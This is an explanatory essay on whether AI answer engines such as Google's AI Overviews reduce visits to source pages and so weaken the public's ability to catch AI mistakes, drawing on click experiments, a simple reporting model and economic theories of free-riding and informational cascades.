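# Do Answer Engines Weaken Society's Ability to Catch AI Mistakes?

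## What is an answer engine, and what is the worry?

An answer engine is a search tool or chatbot that replies to a question with generated text, usually with links to sources, instead of a list of pages. The one most people see is Google's AI Overview, a generated summary on many Google results pages, usually at the top. ChatGPT is also an answer engine when it searches the web before replying.

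Suppose somebody asks a search engine how to get rid of the weeds in their lawn. An older search engine replies with a ranked list of pages, such as a university gardening page, a herbicide company's site, a forum thread and a newspaper column. The searcher opens one or two, sees who published each, and may notice that the university and the herbicide company give different advice. An answer engine replies with a few paragraphs of advice and some small links, which the searcher can open but doesn't need to. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, describe this as a change in who chooses. Google always picked which pages to show, but users used to pick which ones to read and believe. Many just took the first link, but even they landed on a page that somebody had written and could correct.

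An organic click is a click on a link, other than an advertisement, that leads from a results page to an outside website. In a zero-click search, the user opens no outside website from the results page. Zero-click searches existed before generated answers. In the 2010s Google began showing featured snippets, short passages copied from a single web page and placed above the links, and these answered many questions without a click. Unlike a snippet, which copies published text, a generated answer is new, and usually no editor has seen it before the user does.

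### How an answer gets made

The process has three steps, which Google describes in a guide for website owners. The first is retrieval, in which the system looks for relevant pages in Google's index of the web. It often runs several searches at once, a technique called query fan-out. In Google's example, the model might respond to "how to fix a lawn that's full of weeds" by generating further searches for the best lawn herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals or prevent them. Nikola Todorovic, a director in Google's search division, gave the same account on a podcast, as reported by Search Engine Journal. He said the system splits a complex question into parts, retrieves results for each and merges them into one answer. The answer may therefore draw on pages that the typed question alone would not have brought up.

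The question and material from the retrieved pages then go to a language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce more of it, which composes a reply. Engineers call this combination retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. AI Overviews use a custom version of Google's Gemini model alongside the ordinary ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. Without retrieval, a model can only draw on what it absorbed in training, which may be out of date or wrong. Retrieved pages give it better material, but it can still depart from them because it composes new sentences and its training shapes what it writes.

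Finally, the product attaches links to pages that are supposed to support the text. Xu and colleagues explain that AI Overviews are intended to let a reader trace every claim to a particular retrieved page. Google bases its case for the quality of Overviews on this design, saying they "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". An LLM is a large language model, and to hallucinate is to produce fluent statements with no basis. Measurements are needed to establish how often the answers are wrong.

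Mistakes can enter in three places. The lawn question will do for all of them, with invented details:

- **The source is bad.** A page recommends a herbicide that kills the grass along with the weeds, and the answer repeats the recommendation accurately.
- **The answer misstates a good source.** The page recommends the herbicide for one type of grass only, and the answer drops the condition.
- **The answer adds something found in no source.** It gives a dose per square metre that appears on none of the retrieved pages.

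An unsupported claim is a statement in an answer that the cited pages contradict, disagree about or do not contain. The dropped condition and the invented dose can both produce one. The bad recommendation does not, since the cited page makes it. A claim can therefore be unsupported but true, if the invented dose happens to be correct, or supported but false, like the herbicide advice. Likewise, a whole answer is ungrounded if its linked pages do not fully back it up, whether or not it is correct.

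Opening the cited page can expose a dropped condition or an invented dose, but it can't expose a bad source unless the reader already knows something about the subject or checks a second page. Checking an answer means comparing it with something else, such as the cited page, a new search or another AI system. Accepting a wrong AI answer is called overreliance. Readers can do this even after checking, if the thing they checked against contains the same mistake.

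### The products and their reach

Some answer engines appear without the user asking for them. Google shows an AI Overview in an ordinary search when its systems judge that it would add something and is likely to be of high quality, and withholds it on sensitive, explicit, dangerous or fast-changing topics. Google does not publish the exact criteria. Xu and colleagues point out that many users may not realise that a machine wrote the text. Google's *AI features and your website* presents Overviews as a way to get the gist of a complicated topic and a starting point for exploring links. Much of the dispute is about whether readers treat them as a starting point.

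AI Mode is Google's conversational search interface, in which a generated reply replaces the list of results and the user can ask follow-up questions. According to Kanchwala's October 2026 news report, *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI Mode queries are about three times as long as traditional searches. In July, Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience.

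People choose to open chatbots with web search, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini app, and can use them for many tasks other than looking things up. A chatbot may search before it replies, or it may answer from training alone, in which case there may be no link to open.

All of these have very large audiences. Pichai (2026) reported in *I/O 2026* that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in May and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. Rijo (2026) reported in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* that the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier, by the time Google's parent company, Alphabet, published results on 28 October. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users as of 29 September, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

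These figures can't be meaningfully added together, because some are weekly and others monthly, and because Google has not disclosed how far the audiences of AI Overviews and AI Mode overlap, as EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* notes. The ChatGPT figure may also count some people more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* traces that doubt to a footnote in a 2025 study by researchers at OpenAI and elsewhere, which counted logged-in users by account and everyone else by browser cookie. Surveys avoid double counting but are narrower in scope. In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey cited by EconoTimes, 49% of US adults had used an AI chatbot and 24% used one daily. None of these figures measures how many factual questions people ask, or how often they take the first answer as final.

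### Why relying on others is normal

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985), written before the web existed, gives a good reason to doubt that people should simply open the links. The philosopher John Hardwig begins it by listing things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs but not for all of them, since there is too much evidence and life is too short.

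Epistemic dependence is believing something on another's word without having, or being able to assess, the evidence for it. In Hardwig's account, B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe some proposition, p. B might know, for example, that A is a cancer researcher who has done the necessary work. That isn't evidence about cancer, and the case for p gets no stronger when B learns that A has evidence for it. B may be unable to do the research, judge it or even follow it. Hardwig rejects the objection that A's reliability is itself a kind of evidence for p, but adds that the point matters little because B's reasons would still depend on A's.

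Hardwig concludes that B is being rational, often more so than someone who insists on working everything out alone. A person who tried to do that for every belief would end up with crude and untested ones. Experts also rely on others for most of what they use. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained, and observes that scientists repeat each other's experiments only when the experiment is important and something about it looks fishy.

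But the argument holds only if the chain of appeals ends with someone who has the evidence. A layperson can ask other experts about the first one, but is then relying on those experts too. Hardwig also thinks bias and bad faith matter less among peers than between an expert and a layperson, because peers can test each other's arguments and the offenders "will be found out". So most people can defer to experts as long as a few can test what the experts claim.

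A reader who uses an answer engine relies on it to summarize its sources accurately, and on the writers of those sources to have done the original work, such as running a herbicide trial or interviewing a witness. The reader can have good reason to trust the engine if its answers are usually right, but nobody can know that they are unless someone has compared a fair number of them with the evidence. A person who never opens a link may therefore be reasonable, and a society with many such people may be fine. The question is whether anyone still checks the answers, and whether what they find reaches whoever can fix the mistakes.

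### The worry as two chains

The case for worry takes two routes, both of which start from fewer visits to the source pages.

One concern is that if fewer people visit sources, fewer will compare an answer with its source, spot a discrepancy and report it to the company that runs the engine, to the website or in public. Fewer mistakes would then be corrected. This would weaken distributed error detection, in which many unconnected readers find and report mistakes with no one in charge. It doesn't require most readers to be careful. If one lawn owner in a thousand opens the page, sees that the herbicide is wrong for their grass and complains, the other 999 can benefit if somebody acts on the complaint.

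The other route is through writers. Fewer visits mean less income for sites that rely on advertising, and fewer contributors for sites that recruit volunteers from among their readers. These sites then produce less of the first-hand reporting, research, reference writing and testimony that answer engines draw on, which leaves less to check an answer against. Xu and colleagues treat the loss of income as a nearly automatic result of fewer visits, because advertising is digital publishers' main source of revenue. Google tells site owners that unique, first-hand material will probably do more for their visibility in AI answers than anything else in its guide. That gives them a reason to produce such material, but visibility doesn't fund the work unless people click through or somebody pays for it in another way.

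The harm through readers could begin with the next search, while the harm through writers would probably take years. The slower harm would also affect people who open every link, because checking links doesn't help when nobody has written the page that would have exposed the mistake.

Each link in these chains can fail separately. Visits may not fall by much, or the lost visits may be ones in which nobody would have compared anything. Pichai said in July that AI features in Search were sending billions of clicks to websites every week, but without an earlier figure, that number doesn't show whether clicks rose or fell. Readers who noticed mistakes may seldom have reported them, or their reports may have had no effect. In either case, little would be lost. Companies, journalists, researchers or other AI systems may catch what readers used to catch. Publishers may replace advertising with subscriptions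 or licence fees, and a site that has to cut back may drop its rewrites of other people's work before its original reporting. EconoTimes reports that site owners can also withhold their pages from Google's AI features, but they then get no traffic from those features.

The number of uncaught mistakes also depends on how many mistakes there are. As a made-up example, if 10% of a million answers are wrong and people catch half of the mistakes, 50,000 go uncaught. If only 4% are wrong and people catch none, 40,000 go uncaught. Fewer mistakes go uncaught in the second case, even though society has lost its ability to catch them. Someone who cares only about today's total would prefer that case, but anyone who expects error rates to rise again, or thinks the rare remaining mistakes will be the serious ones, has reason to prefer the first.

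## How could fewer clicks lead to fewer caught mistakes?

A small model illustrates how much the reporting of mistakes depends on readers opening sources, though two of its numbers are guesses.

Suppose an answer contains a mistake. Let *a* be the chance that a reader opens a source, *d* the chance that someone who opens it notices the mistake, and *r* the chance that someone who notices it reports it. Each reader then produces a report with chance a·d·r. If *n* people read the answer and act independently, the chance that nobody reports it is (1 − a·d·r)^n, so the chance of at least one report is:

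1 − (1 − a·d·r)^n

The values d = 5% and r = 1% are guesses. Two values of *a* come from a field experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). People opened an outside website in 46% of searches when the researchers hid the AI Overview and in 28% when they left it in place. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower value, with people clicking a cited link in about 1% of visits to pages with an Overview.

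| Readers who see the mistake | No AI summary (a = 46%) | AI summary (a = 28%) | Cited links only (a = 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 21% | 13% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 75% | 5% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 39% |

A results page without an AI summary has no AI mistake to catch, so the 46% column represents how often readers would look further if the AI answer didn't end so many of their searches.

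With 100,000 readers, somebody almost certainly reports the mistake whether 46% or 28% of them open a source. Fewer clicks therefore leave mistakes unreported mainly on questions that fewer people ask. With 100 readers, the chance that anyone reports the mistake drops from 2.3% to 1.4%, which across a thousand such questions means about 14 reported mistakes instead of 23. The difference in that chance is largest, at 18 percentage points, for questions with around 5,500 readers. On popular questions, reports also come later. On average, about 4,300 people read the mistake before anyone reports it if 46% open a source, and about 7,100 if 28% do.

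The 1% column shows far fewer caught mistakes, probably too few, because a reader can also discover a mistake on a page that the answer doesn't cite. The 28% figure leads to an overestimate, since many people who open an outside page aren't comparing it with anything.

### What the model leaves out

Some readers spot a mistake without opening a source. A groundskeeper who reads that a herbicide is safe for every lawn may already know better. Let *k* be the chance that a reader recognises the mistake from prior knowledge. Each reader's chance of reporting it is then roughly r·(a·d + k). If *k* is 1%, the chance of a report at 10,000 readers is 96% without a summary and 91% with one. Even if only 1% of readers open a source, the chance is 65%, compared with 5% when *k* is zero. Clicks therefore matter far less than they do in the table. But people mostly look up things they don't know, and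 *k* is probably lowest for obscure questions, which also have the fewest readers.

The formula also assumes that readers notice mistakes independently, so a big enough crowd would catch any mistake. But real readers share blind spots. If half of all mistakes are too technical for any reader to notice, and readers who open a source notice the rest 10% of the time, *d* still averages 5%. Yet at 10,000 readers, the chance of a report falls from 90% to 49% without a summary, and from 75% to 47% with one. No audience size can raise it above 50%. Shared blind spots make crowds less useful than the table suggests, and at this audience size they also make lost clicks matter less.

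The same problem affects a reader who asks a second AI system to check the first. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) gives the example of a person who catches 80% of hazards working with an AI that catches 60%. If their misses are unrelated, the pair misses only 8% (20% of 40%). But if the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, the pair misses 20%, the same as the person alone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) applies this to AI systems that check other AI systems. If they fail on the same cases, the measured share of verified work can hold steady while the true share falls. In an extreme case, some participants in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) fact-checked a chatbot by asking the same chatbot.

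*n* should also count only the people who saw the same mistake, and answer engines don't give everyone the same text. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sent 200 queries on each of three consumer topics to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini, daily for nine days and also at ten-minute intervals. The same query could return a different answer with different sources. The content of the cited pages had mostly stayed the same, so the variation came mainly from the engines. Sielinski counted citations rather than mistakes, so the study can't show how often a particular false sentence recurs. But if 10,000 people ask a question and the mistake appears in one answer out of ten, *n* is 1,000, and at a = 28% the chance of a report falls from 75% to 13%.

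Varying answers also make mistakes harder to correct. When a reader fixes a mistake on a Wikipedia page, the next visitor sees the corrected page, but a generated answer has no shared page to fix. The company that runs the answer engine has to work out from a complaint whether the fault lay in the source, the retrieval or the wording, and whether it will recur. An employee who repeats the search may get a correct answer. But variation can help people catch mistakes, because two people who discover that they got different answers to the same question have a reason to check.

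### When is checking worth the trouble?

The model holds *a* fixed, but readers decide whether to check, and a sensible reader checks only when it is worth the effort. Let *q* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the effort, in the same units as *L*, of a check that would catch any mistake. Checking is worthwhile when q·L is greater than c, which means the error rate *q* is above c/L.

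In a worked example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a reviewer checks figures in a draft against a company's financial statement. Each look-up takes 3 minutes, and each missed mistake wastes 10 hours. A full check takes nine look-ups, or 27 minutes, which is 4.5% of 10 hours, so it saves time on average only if more than 4.5% of drafts contain a mistake. A single look-up caught 32% of the planted mistakes, so by the same arithmetic it saves time at any error rate above about 1.6%. The reviewer was an AI model. It checked more when the experimenters told it that the error rate was higher, but that isn't direct evidence about people.

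Better accuracy lowers *q*, so each check brings less benefit for the same effort. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) derives this for a worker who can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. In the model, the benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, so if errors fall from 35% to 5%, the same amount of checking brings a seventh of the benefit. A slight change in the worker's skill or the AI's quality can also switch the worker's best choice from doing the whole task by hand to handing it over without checking anything, even though nobody in the model is lazy or biased.

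Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* found something similar among 181 professional recruiters. Each judged 44 CVs for a software job, with help from an AI whose quality was randomly assigned. The recruiters knew roughly how good their AI was. Those with the better AI spent less time and effort and judged the candidates less accurately than those with the worse one. The recruiters had a financial incentive to choose well, which someone looking up a fact usually lacks.

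People are less likely to check an answer when checking is harder, just as they are when errors are rarer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants judged AI answers with the help of the source document, passages from it, or an AI-written explanation. Answer engines often produce summaries, and participants who had the explanation relied more on the AI when its answer was a summary or list, possibly because such answers take more work to verify.

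None of this has to hurt the individual reader. Suppose 15% of answers are wrong, and a reader checks 40% of all answers and catches every mistake in those. The reader still accepts the mistakes in the other 60%, so 9% of all answers mislead them. Now suppose the error rate falls to 9% and the reader stops checking. They are misled as often as before and have saved some time, but other people no longer benefit from their checks. Over 100,000 answers, readers like this one used to catch 6,000 mistakes and, at r = 1%, report 60 of them. Now they report none, and 9,000 mistakes remain for somebody else to find.

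### Who checks on behalf of others?

A reader who notices the wrong herbicide has already saved their own lawn. Reporting the mistake takes a few minutes and mostly benefits strangers. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, traces this free-rider problem to the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that members of a large group have good reason to leave the work to others because each gets only a small share of the group's gain. Hila argues that handing work to AI can turn into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does best by not contributing, even though everyone would be better off if all contributed.

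The political economist Elinor Ostrom, one of Olson's critics, found that people often cooperate when they deal with each other repeatedly and can talk to each other. The regular editors of a Wikipedia article seem to fit that description, while people who each read a private answer and never meet seem more like Olson's large group.

In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Grossman and Stiglitz describe a related problem in financial markets. They imagine traders who can either pay for information about an asset or just watch its price. Informed traders buy when they learn that the asset is worth more than it costs, which pushes the price up, so anyone watching the price learns something for free. As more traders pay for information, the price reveals more and there is less to gain by paying. The share of traders who pay stops changing when both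 groups do equally well.

But the price can't reveal everything. If it did, nobody would pay for information. And if nobody paid, the price would reveal nothing, so somebody could profit by paying. The market needs prices to be wrong often enough to reward the people who keep them roughly right. In the paper's main example, the gap between the actual price and a perfectly informative one is:

1 − ρ² = (e^(2γc) − 1) / Q

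Here ρ is the correlation between the price and the information for sale, *c* is what the information costs, and γ is how much traders dislike risk. *Q* compares the variation in the asset's return that traders can learn about with the variation nobody can predict. The gap shrinks as information gets cheaper or better. Random noise in the supply of the asset doesn't appear in the formula. More noise makes the price less informative, but it also leads more traders to pay for information, and the two effects cancel exactly.

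If answers are like prices and the people who check them are like informed traders, part of this is reassuring, because people would check less as answers improved but start again if answers got worse. But informed traders profit from what others don't know, and their trades move the price whether or not they want to share what they know. A reader who checks an answer makes no such profit, and any mistake they find stays there unless they report it. Readers also have to notice that answers have got worse, which is difficult if few of them have been checking.

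Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, adds an AI model to Rogers' paradox, a result from the study of culture about populations in which people can make the effort to learn for themselves or simply copy others. Copying spreads until so many copies are out of date that it is no more beneficial than learning. In Le's version, people ask an AI model that learns from what people write. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and the effort of finding it out subtracts 0.3 for everyone. The AI's accuracy then settles at 70%, and people are on average no better off than they were without it.

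The result changes when answers are easy to check. If checking takes 0.05 off a person's payoff and lets them find out for themselves when an answer is wrong, the average payoff settles at about 0.93. Le derived and simulated this but did not test it on real users. It also depends on checkers recording what they find, because the next AI model can't learn from checks that people keep to themselves.

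### What does silence tell the next reader?

If thousands of people have used an answer and nobody has complained, the next reader may reasonably think it's safe. How safe it is depends on how many of those people opened a source, which the reader can't tell from the lack of complaints. Suppose 10% of answers are wrong, and people never report a correct one. If 10,000 people have read an answer without reporting it, the chance that it is wrong falls to about 1% if 46% of them opened a source, but only to 9.6% if 1% did.

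This is close to what economists call an informational cascade, in which people sensibly copy those before them and ignore their own information. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each person gets a private hint, which is right with probability *p*, and sees earlier people's choices but not their hints.

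Say Ana gets a good hint and adopts. Ben also gets a good hint and adopts, though with a bad one he would have tossed a coin. Chloe sees two adoptions, which outweigh her own hint even if it is bad, so she adopts too. Dev learns nothing from Chloe's choice, because she would have adopted either way. He is in the same position she was in, so he adopts, as does everyone after him. A thousand people may end up agreeing based on one or two hints.

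If *p* is 75%, the crowd settles on the wrong choice about 19% of the time, though a thousand people who pooled their hints would almost never get it wrong. A slightly better-informed leader can make this worse. If Ana's hint is a little more reliable than everyone else's, Ben ignores his own and follows her, so the crowd depends on one hint, whereas if hers is a little less reliable, Ben uses his own and everyone after him has more information. An answer engine that is slightly more accurate than its readers could have the same effect as a better-informed leader, because each reader would drop a doubt that might have exposed the mistake when combined with other readers' doubts.

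The cascade model doesn't fit search perfectly, because people who search usually can't see what other searchers did. Cascades seem more likely once people repost answers or publish them on their own pages. They are also easy to break, since they rest on so little evidence. With *p* at 75%, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that the crowd ends up right 81% of the time. That rises to 86% if, on average, one extra hint becomes public for every thousand people, and to 98% with ten hints per thousand. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of three decades of this research, concludes that watching others can pool information efficiently or stop people learning altogether.

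### Could a few good checkers be enough?

If one published correction can change a crowd's mind, perhaps it doesn't matter much that ordinary readers have stopped clicking. Having many readers never guaranteed that someone would catch a mistake. In the model, a mistake seen by 100 readers has a 98% chance of going unreported, even without an AI summary.

A small group that checks carefully can catch mistakes more reliably than a large group of ordinary readers. Suppose ten experts check an answer, and each has a 50% chance of noticing the mistake and a 50% chance of reporting it if they do. The chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.75^10, or 94%. That is slightly higher than the chance with 10,000 ordinary readers when 46% of them open a source. A model by Grossman and Stiglitz offers some support for this. As the information for sale gets close to perfect, the share of traders who buy it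 shrinks towards zero, yet the price becomes almost perfectly informative.

However, ten experts can't read every answer to rarely asked questions, and those are the questions where the lost clicks do the most damage. The experts can test a sample, estimate how often the engine is wrong and find recurring faults, such as a tendency to leave out conditions, but they would miss most one-off mistakes.

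The experts also need a reason to keep looking for mistakes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that paying people for accuracy stops motivating effort as the AI they work with improves, since someone who just copies the AI earns almost as much. It proposes auditing some of their work with hidden checks, which can keep people trying at a finite cost however good the AI becomes.

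Automatic checkers could cover many more answers, but people may then lose the skill to check answers themselves when the checkers fail. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) gives a worked example in which a stronger automatic checker raises an organisation's detection rate from 86.8% to 99.3% while it is running. When it stops, the staff initially catch 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% in an organisation with a weaker checker, because they have had less practice. Free-riding can't explain this, since each organisation in the model bears the full cost of the errors it misses. The stronger checker still lowers the best achievable expected cost when the risk of an outage is included.

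## How far do answer engines reduce visits to sources?

The 46% and 28% in the model above come from an experiment that Agarwal and Sen ran in January and February 2026. They chose at random who saw AI Overviews. Without random assignment, comparing searches with and without an Overview can mislead, because Google decides which searches get one, and people might click less on those searches anyway.

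The researchers recruited US adults through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. Participants had to use Google as their main search engine and desktop Chrome as their only browser. The extension checked their browsing history so that the researchers could exclude people who used the computer almost only for paid surveys. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, 3,710 people started the screening and 1,065 ended up in the study. The researchers also excluded 19 people who turned out to rate search results for Google.

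For 396 participants, the extension only recorded what they did. For 374, it removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. Over 95% of people in the first two groups said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. The table shows results from the paper's April draft. The table's first two rows include searches where Google produced an Overview but the extension hid it.

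| | Overviews left in place | Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google supplied an Overview: organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google supplied an Overview: zero-click searches | 72% | 54% |
| No Overview: organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| No Overview: zero-click searches | 50% | 47% |

The last two rows serve as a placebo test because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups should have behaved alike there, and the small differences between them could easily be chance. On pages with an Overview, leaving it in place cut clicks by 38% and made a zero-click search a third more likely. In the June revision, Agarwal and Sen estimate these effects at 39.8% and 34.5%.

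About 60% of participants kept the extension after the two weeks. The researchers then swapped the groups, so that people who had been seeing Overviews stopped seeing them and the others started. Sen said in an interview for Seufert's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that people again clicked more when the extension hid the Overviews.

People made 0.64 organic clicks per search when Overviews were hidden and 0.52 when they weren't, a drop of about a fifth. These averages cover all searches, including the majority that had no Overview, so the drop would grow if Google showed Overviews on more searches, even if the effect of each one stayed the same.

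People could make up for this by searching more, but Agarwal and Sen found no sign that they did. Participants who saw Overviews averaged 98 searches over the two weeks, against 93 for those who didn't. This estimate is imprecise, and by the usual statistical standard, Overviews could have added as many as 22 searches per person or removed as many as 12. The click totals are clearer and already include any change in how often people searched. On searches for which Google supplied an Overview, people who saw it averaged 16 clicks over the two weeks, against 23.5 for people who didn't.

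### Which visits disappear?

Almost all the lost clicks came from searches where the Overview was at the top of the page, where Google put it more than 80% of the time. On those searches, people averaged 0.32 clicks per search with the Overview and 0.60 without it. When the Overview was further down, the averages were 0.68 with it and 0.69 without it. Moving an Overview down might not restore the clicks, because Google chose the positions and might put Overviews lower on searches where people mostly want to visit a website.

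The highest-ranked results lost the most clicks. With the Overview at the top, clicks on the first organic result fell from 0.23 per search to 0.12. If the highest-ranked pages are also the most reliable, which isn't always true, people are visiting the pages most useful for catching a mistake less often.

PPC Land reports that the effect was large for informational searches, where people want to find something out, and that these made up 71% of the total. Agarwal and Sen couldn't detect an effect when people were trying to reach a particular website or buy something, though they had fewer of those searches. So the lost visits come mostly from searches where a factual mistake could mislead somebody.

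Hiding Overviews added about 0.32 clicks per search for participants over 37, the median age, and 0.18 for the rest. It also added more clicks for people who were comfortable with AI tools than for those who weren't. The effect didn't differ clearly between participants who said they trusted AI-generated information and those who trusted it less.

The lost visits would matter less if people had only glanced at the page and left. To test this, Agarwal and Sen looked at how long people stayed on the pages they opened, how often they used the back button to return to the results, and how often they left within ten seconds without doing anything else. None of these measures differed between the groups with and without Overviews. If the extra visits in the group without Overviews had mostly been quick glances, that group should have spent less time per page on average and left quickly more often.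 People wouldn't necessarily have caught mistakes during the lost visits, but there is no sign that Overviews mainly remove worthless visits.

At the end of the study, people with and without Overviews both rated their satisfaction with Google at about 4.0 out of 5, and they gave nearly identical scores for the quality of information and the ease of finding it. Agarwal cautioned in Seufert's interview that people answered these questions after two weeks, when they may have forgotten small gains in convenience.

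Few of the remaining clicks went to pages that the Overview cited. Radsch (2026), in *No Cure Without Evidence?*, puts the share at about 7% of outbound clicks on searches with an Overview. Radsch advocates for publishers' interests and discussed Agarwal and Sen's paper at a seminar, but the figure is close to the 8% that Agarwal and Sen give. Since people made 0.37 clicks per search in the revised data, a 7% share is about one click on a cited page for every 39 searches. If the model from the previous section uses this rate instead of 1%, the chance that any of 10,000 readers reports a mistake rises from 5% to about 12%.

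The experiment covered only desktop computers. Radsch suggests that the losses would be worse on phones, where an Overview fills more of the screen, but the one comparison at hand suggests the opposite. The Decoder's *Google's AI answers are changing user behavior* describes a usability study in which outbound clicks fell by about two-thirds on desktop and by nearly half on mobile when an Overview appeared.

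### AI Mode and a second experiment

Participants sent to AI Mode made 0.36 organic clicks per search, compared with 0.52 in the group whose search pages were unchanged. Their zero-click rate was 70%, compared with 60%. Agarwal and Sen call this part of the study exploratory because many people left it. Some uninstalled the extension, and others installed another that forced Google to show plain web results. Those who stayed probably minded AI Mode least, so they don't represent everyone assigned to it. Even this group rated their satisfaction with AI Mode at only 2.9 out of 5.

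It's also hard to say what counts as one search in a conversation. Agarwal and Sen treated the opening question and all its follow-ups as a single search and added up the clicks. This gives more clicks per search than counting each follow-up separately would, but AI Mode still had the fewest.

A second team, Wang, Gleason, Bart, Wilson and Metaxa, published a similar experiment, also preregistered, in August 2026 as *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. Its 1,100 participants used Google in their everyday browsing. One group had no AI Overviews or AI Mode, and another had only AI Mode. The changes lasted a week, according to Dobler (2026), in *Studie*. The experiment measured the click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click on an outside website. According to Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research*, a summary for search marketers,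 removing the AI features raised this rate by 8.8 percentage points, and using only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points.

The two experiments agree closely about Overviews. In Agarwal and Sen's study, hiding them lowered the zero-click rate across all searches from 60% to 50%, so the share of searches with a click rose by 10 points. That is close to the 8.8 that Wang and colleagues found, although they also removed AI Mode. Two teams with separate participants are unlikely to have got such similar results by chance.

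The two studies agree less about AI Mode, which lowered the share of searches with a click by 10 percentage points in one and 18.8 in the other. Participants dropping out and differences in how each team counted searches could explain part of the gap. Both experiments forced AI Mode on participants, so the drop may be smaller among people who choose it for long questions and use ordinary search for everything else.

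Lazuk reports that participants in the second experiment responded to AI Mode with fewer but longer search sessions. They trusted the information less, felt less in control, and complained about a lack of varied sources and difficulty reaching particular websites. The share who used a competing search engine, such as Bing or DuckDuckGo, rose by 11.2 percentage points, so some of the visits missing from Google may have happened through its competitors. Google has less reason to fear this switching if people can't find a competitor without generated answers.

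Both experiments are about Google Search, so they can't show how many sources people would have opened if they hadn't asked ChatGPT or another chatbot.

### What people do in ordinary browsing

The participants in both experiments knew that researchers were recording their browsing, and Agarwal and Sen recruited people who take part in paid studies. The Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, studied a more representative group. In March 2025, 900 US adults from an existing survey panel let an app record the pages they visited. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% produced an AI summary.

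Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* reports that people clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one, and the lowest figure in the model comes from this result. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary and 16% of visits to pages without one.

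Nobody assigned these people to see summaries, so the differences are associations. A person who types "how many ounces in a pound" wants one number and would probably leave after reading it on any results page, while someone who types "sofas" wants to look at shops. If Google shows an Overview for the first search but not the second, people will click less on pages with Overviews even if the Overviews have no effect.

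Chapekis and colleagues, the Pew researchers who ran the study, tried to reduce this problem with a regression, a statistical method for comparing searches that are alike in other ways. They accounted for a search's length, whether it began with a question word and whether it had both a noun and a verb, since all of these make an Overview more likely. They also accounted for some people clicking more than others. Searches with Overviews still had fewer clicks. For searches that weren't phrased as questions and didn't have both a noun and a verb, they estimated that the odds of clicking a result were about 47% lower with an Overview if the search was two words long, and 39% lower if it was ten.

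The result for ending a session is weaker. Overviews were associated with roughly 60% higher odds of doing so for most searches, but only about 18% higher odds for searches that began with a question word. Even without an Overview, people were more likely to end a session after one of these question searches. The regression can compare searches only by their wording, so it can't account for differences in what people wanted when they typed similar words. Chapekis and colleagues say their data can't show cause and effect.

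Among Agarwal and Sen's participants who saw Google as normal, searches with an Overview had 40% fewer clicks than searches without one, the same sort of comparison Pew made. Hiding Overviews at random showed that they caused a 38% drop. So simply comparing searches with and without Overviews gave nearly the right answer, at least for these participants in early 2026.

PPC Land reports that Google objected to Pew's study when it came out, citing "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". One weakness is that the app recorded web addresses but not page contents, so the researchers had to run each search again in April to find out whether it produced an Overview. Some pages will have changed by then. If those changes were random, they would tend to make the gap between pages with and without an Overview look smaller than it was.

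The same weakness may help explain why Pew found so few clicks overall. Pew counted a click only if the next page a person visited was among the links found in April. If that page had dropped out of the results by then, Pew recorded the person as leaving Google for a different site. Agarwal and Sen recorded clicks as they happened and found that half of searches without an Overview led to a click, compared with Pew's 15%.

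The drop in click rates is therefore much better established than the rates themselves. Pew's figures, which count clicks on both results and cited links, are 15% without an Overview and 9% with one. With these rates, the chance in the previous section's model that at least one of 10,000 readers reports a mistake is 53% without an Overview and 36% with one, instead of 90% and 75%.

### The case that clicks are holding up

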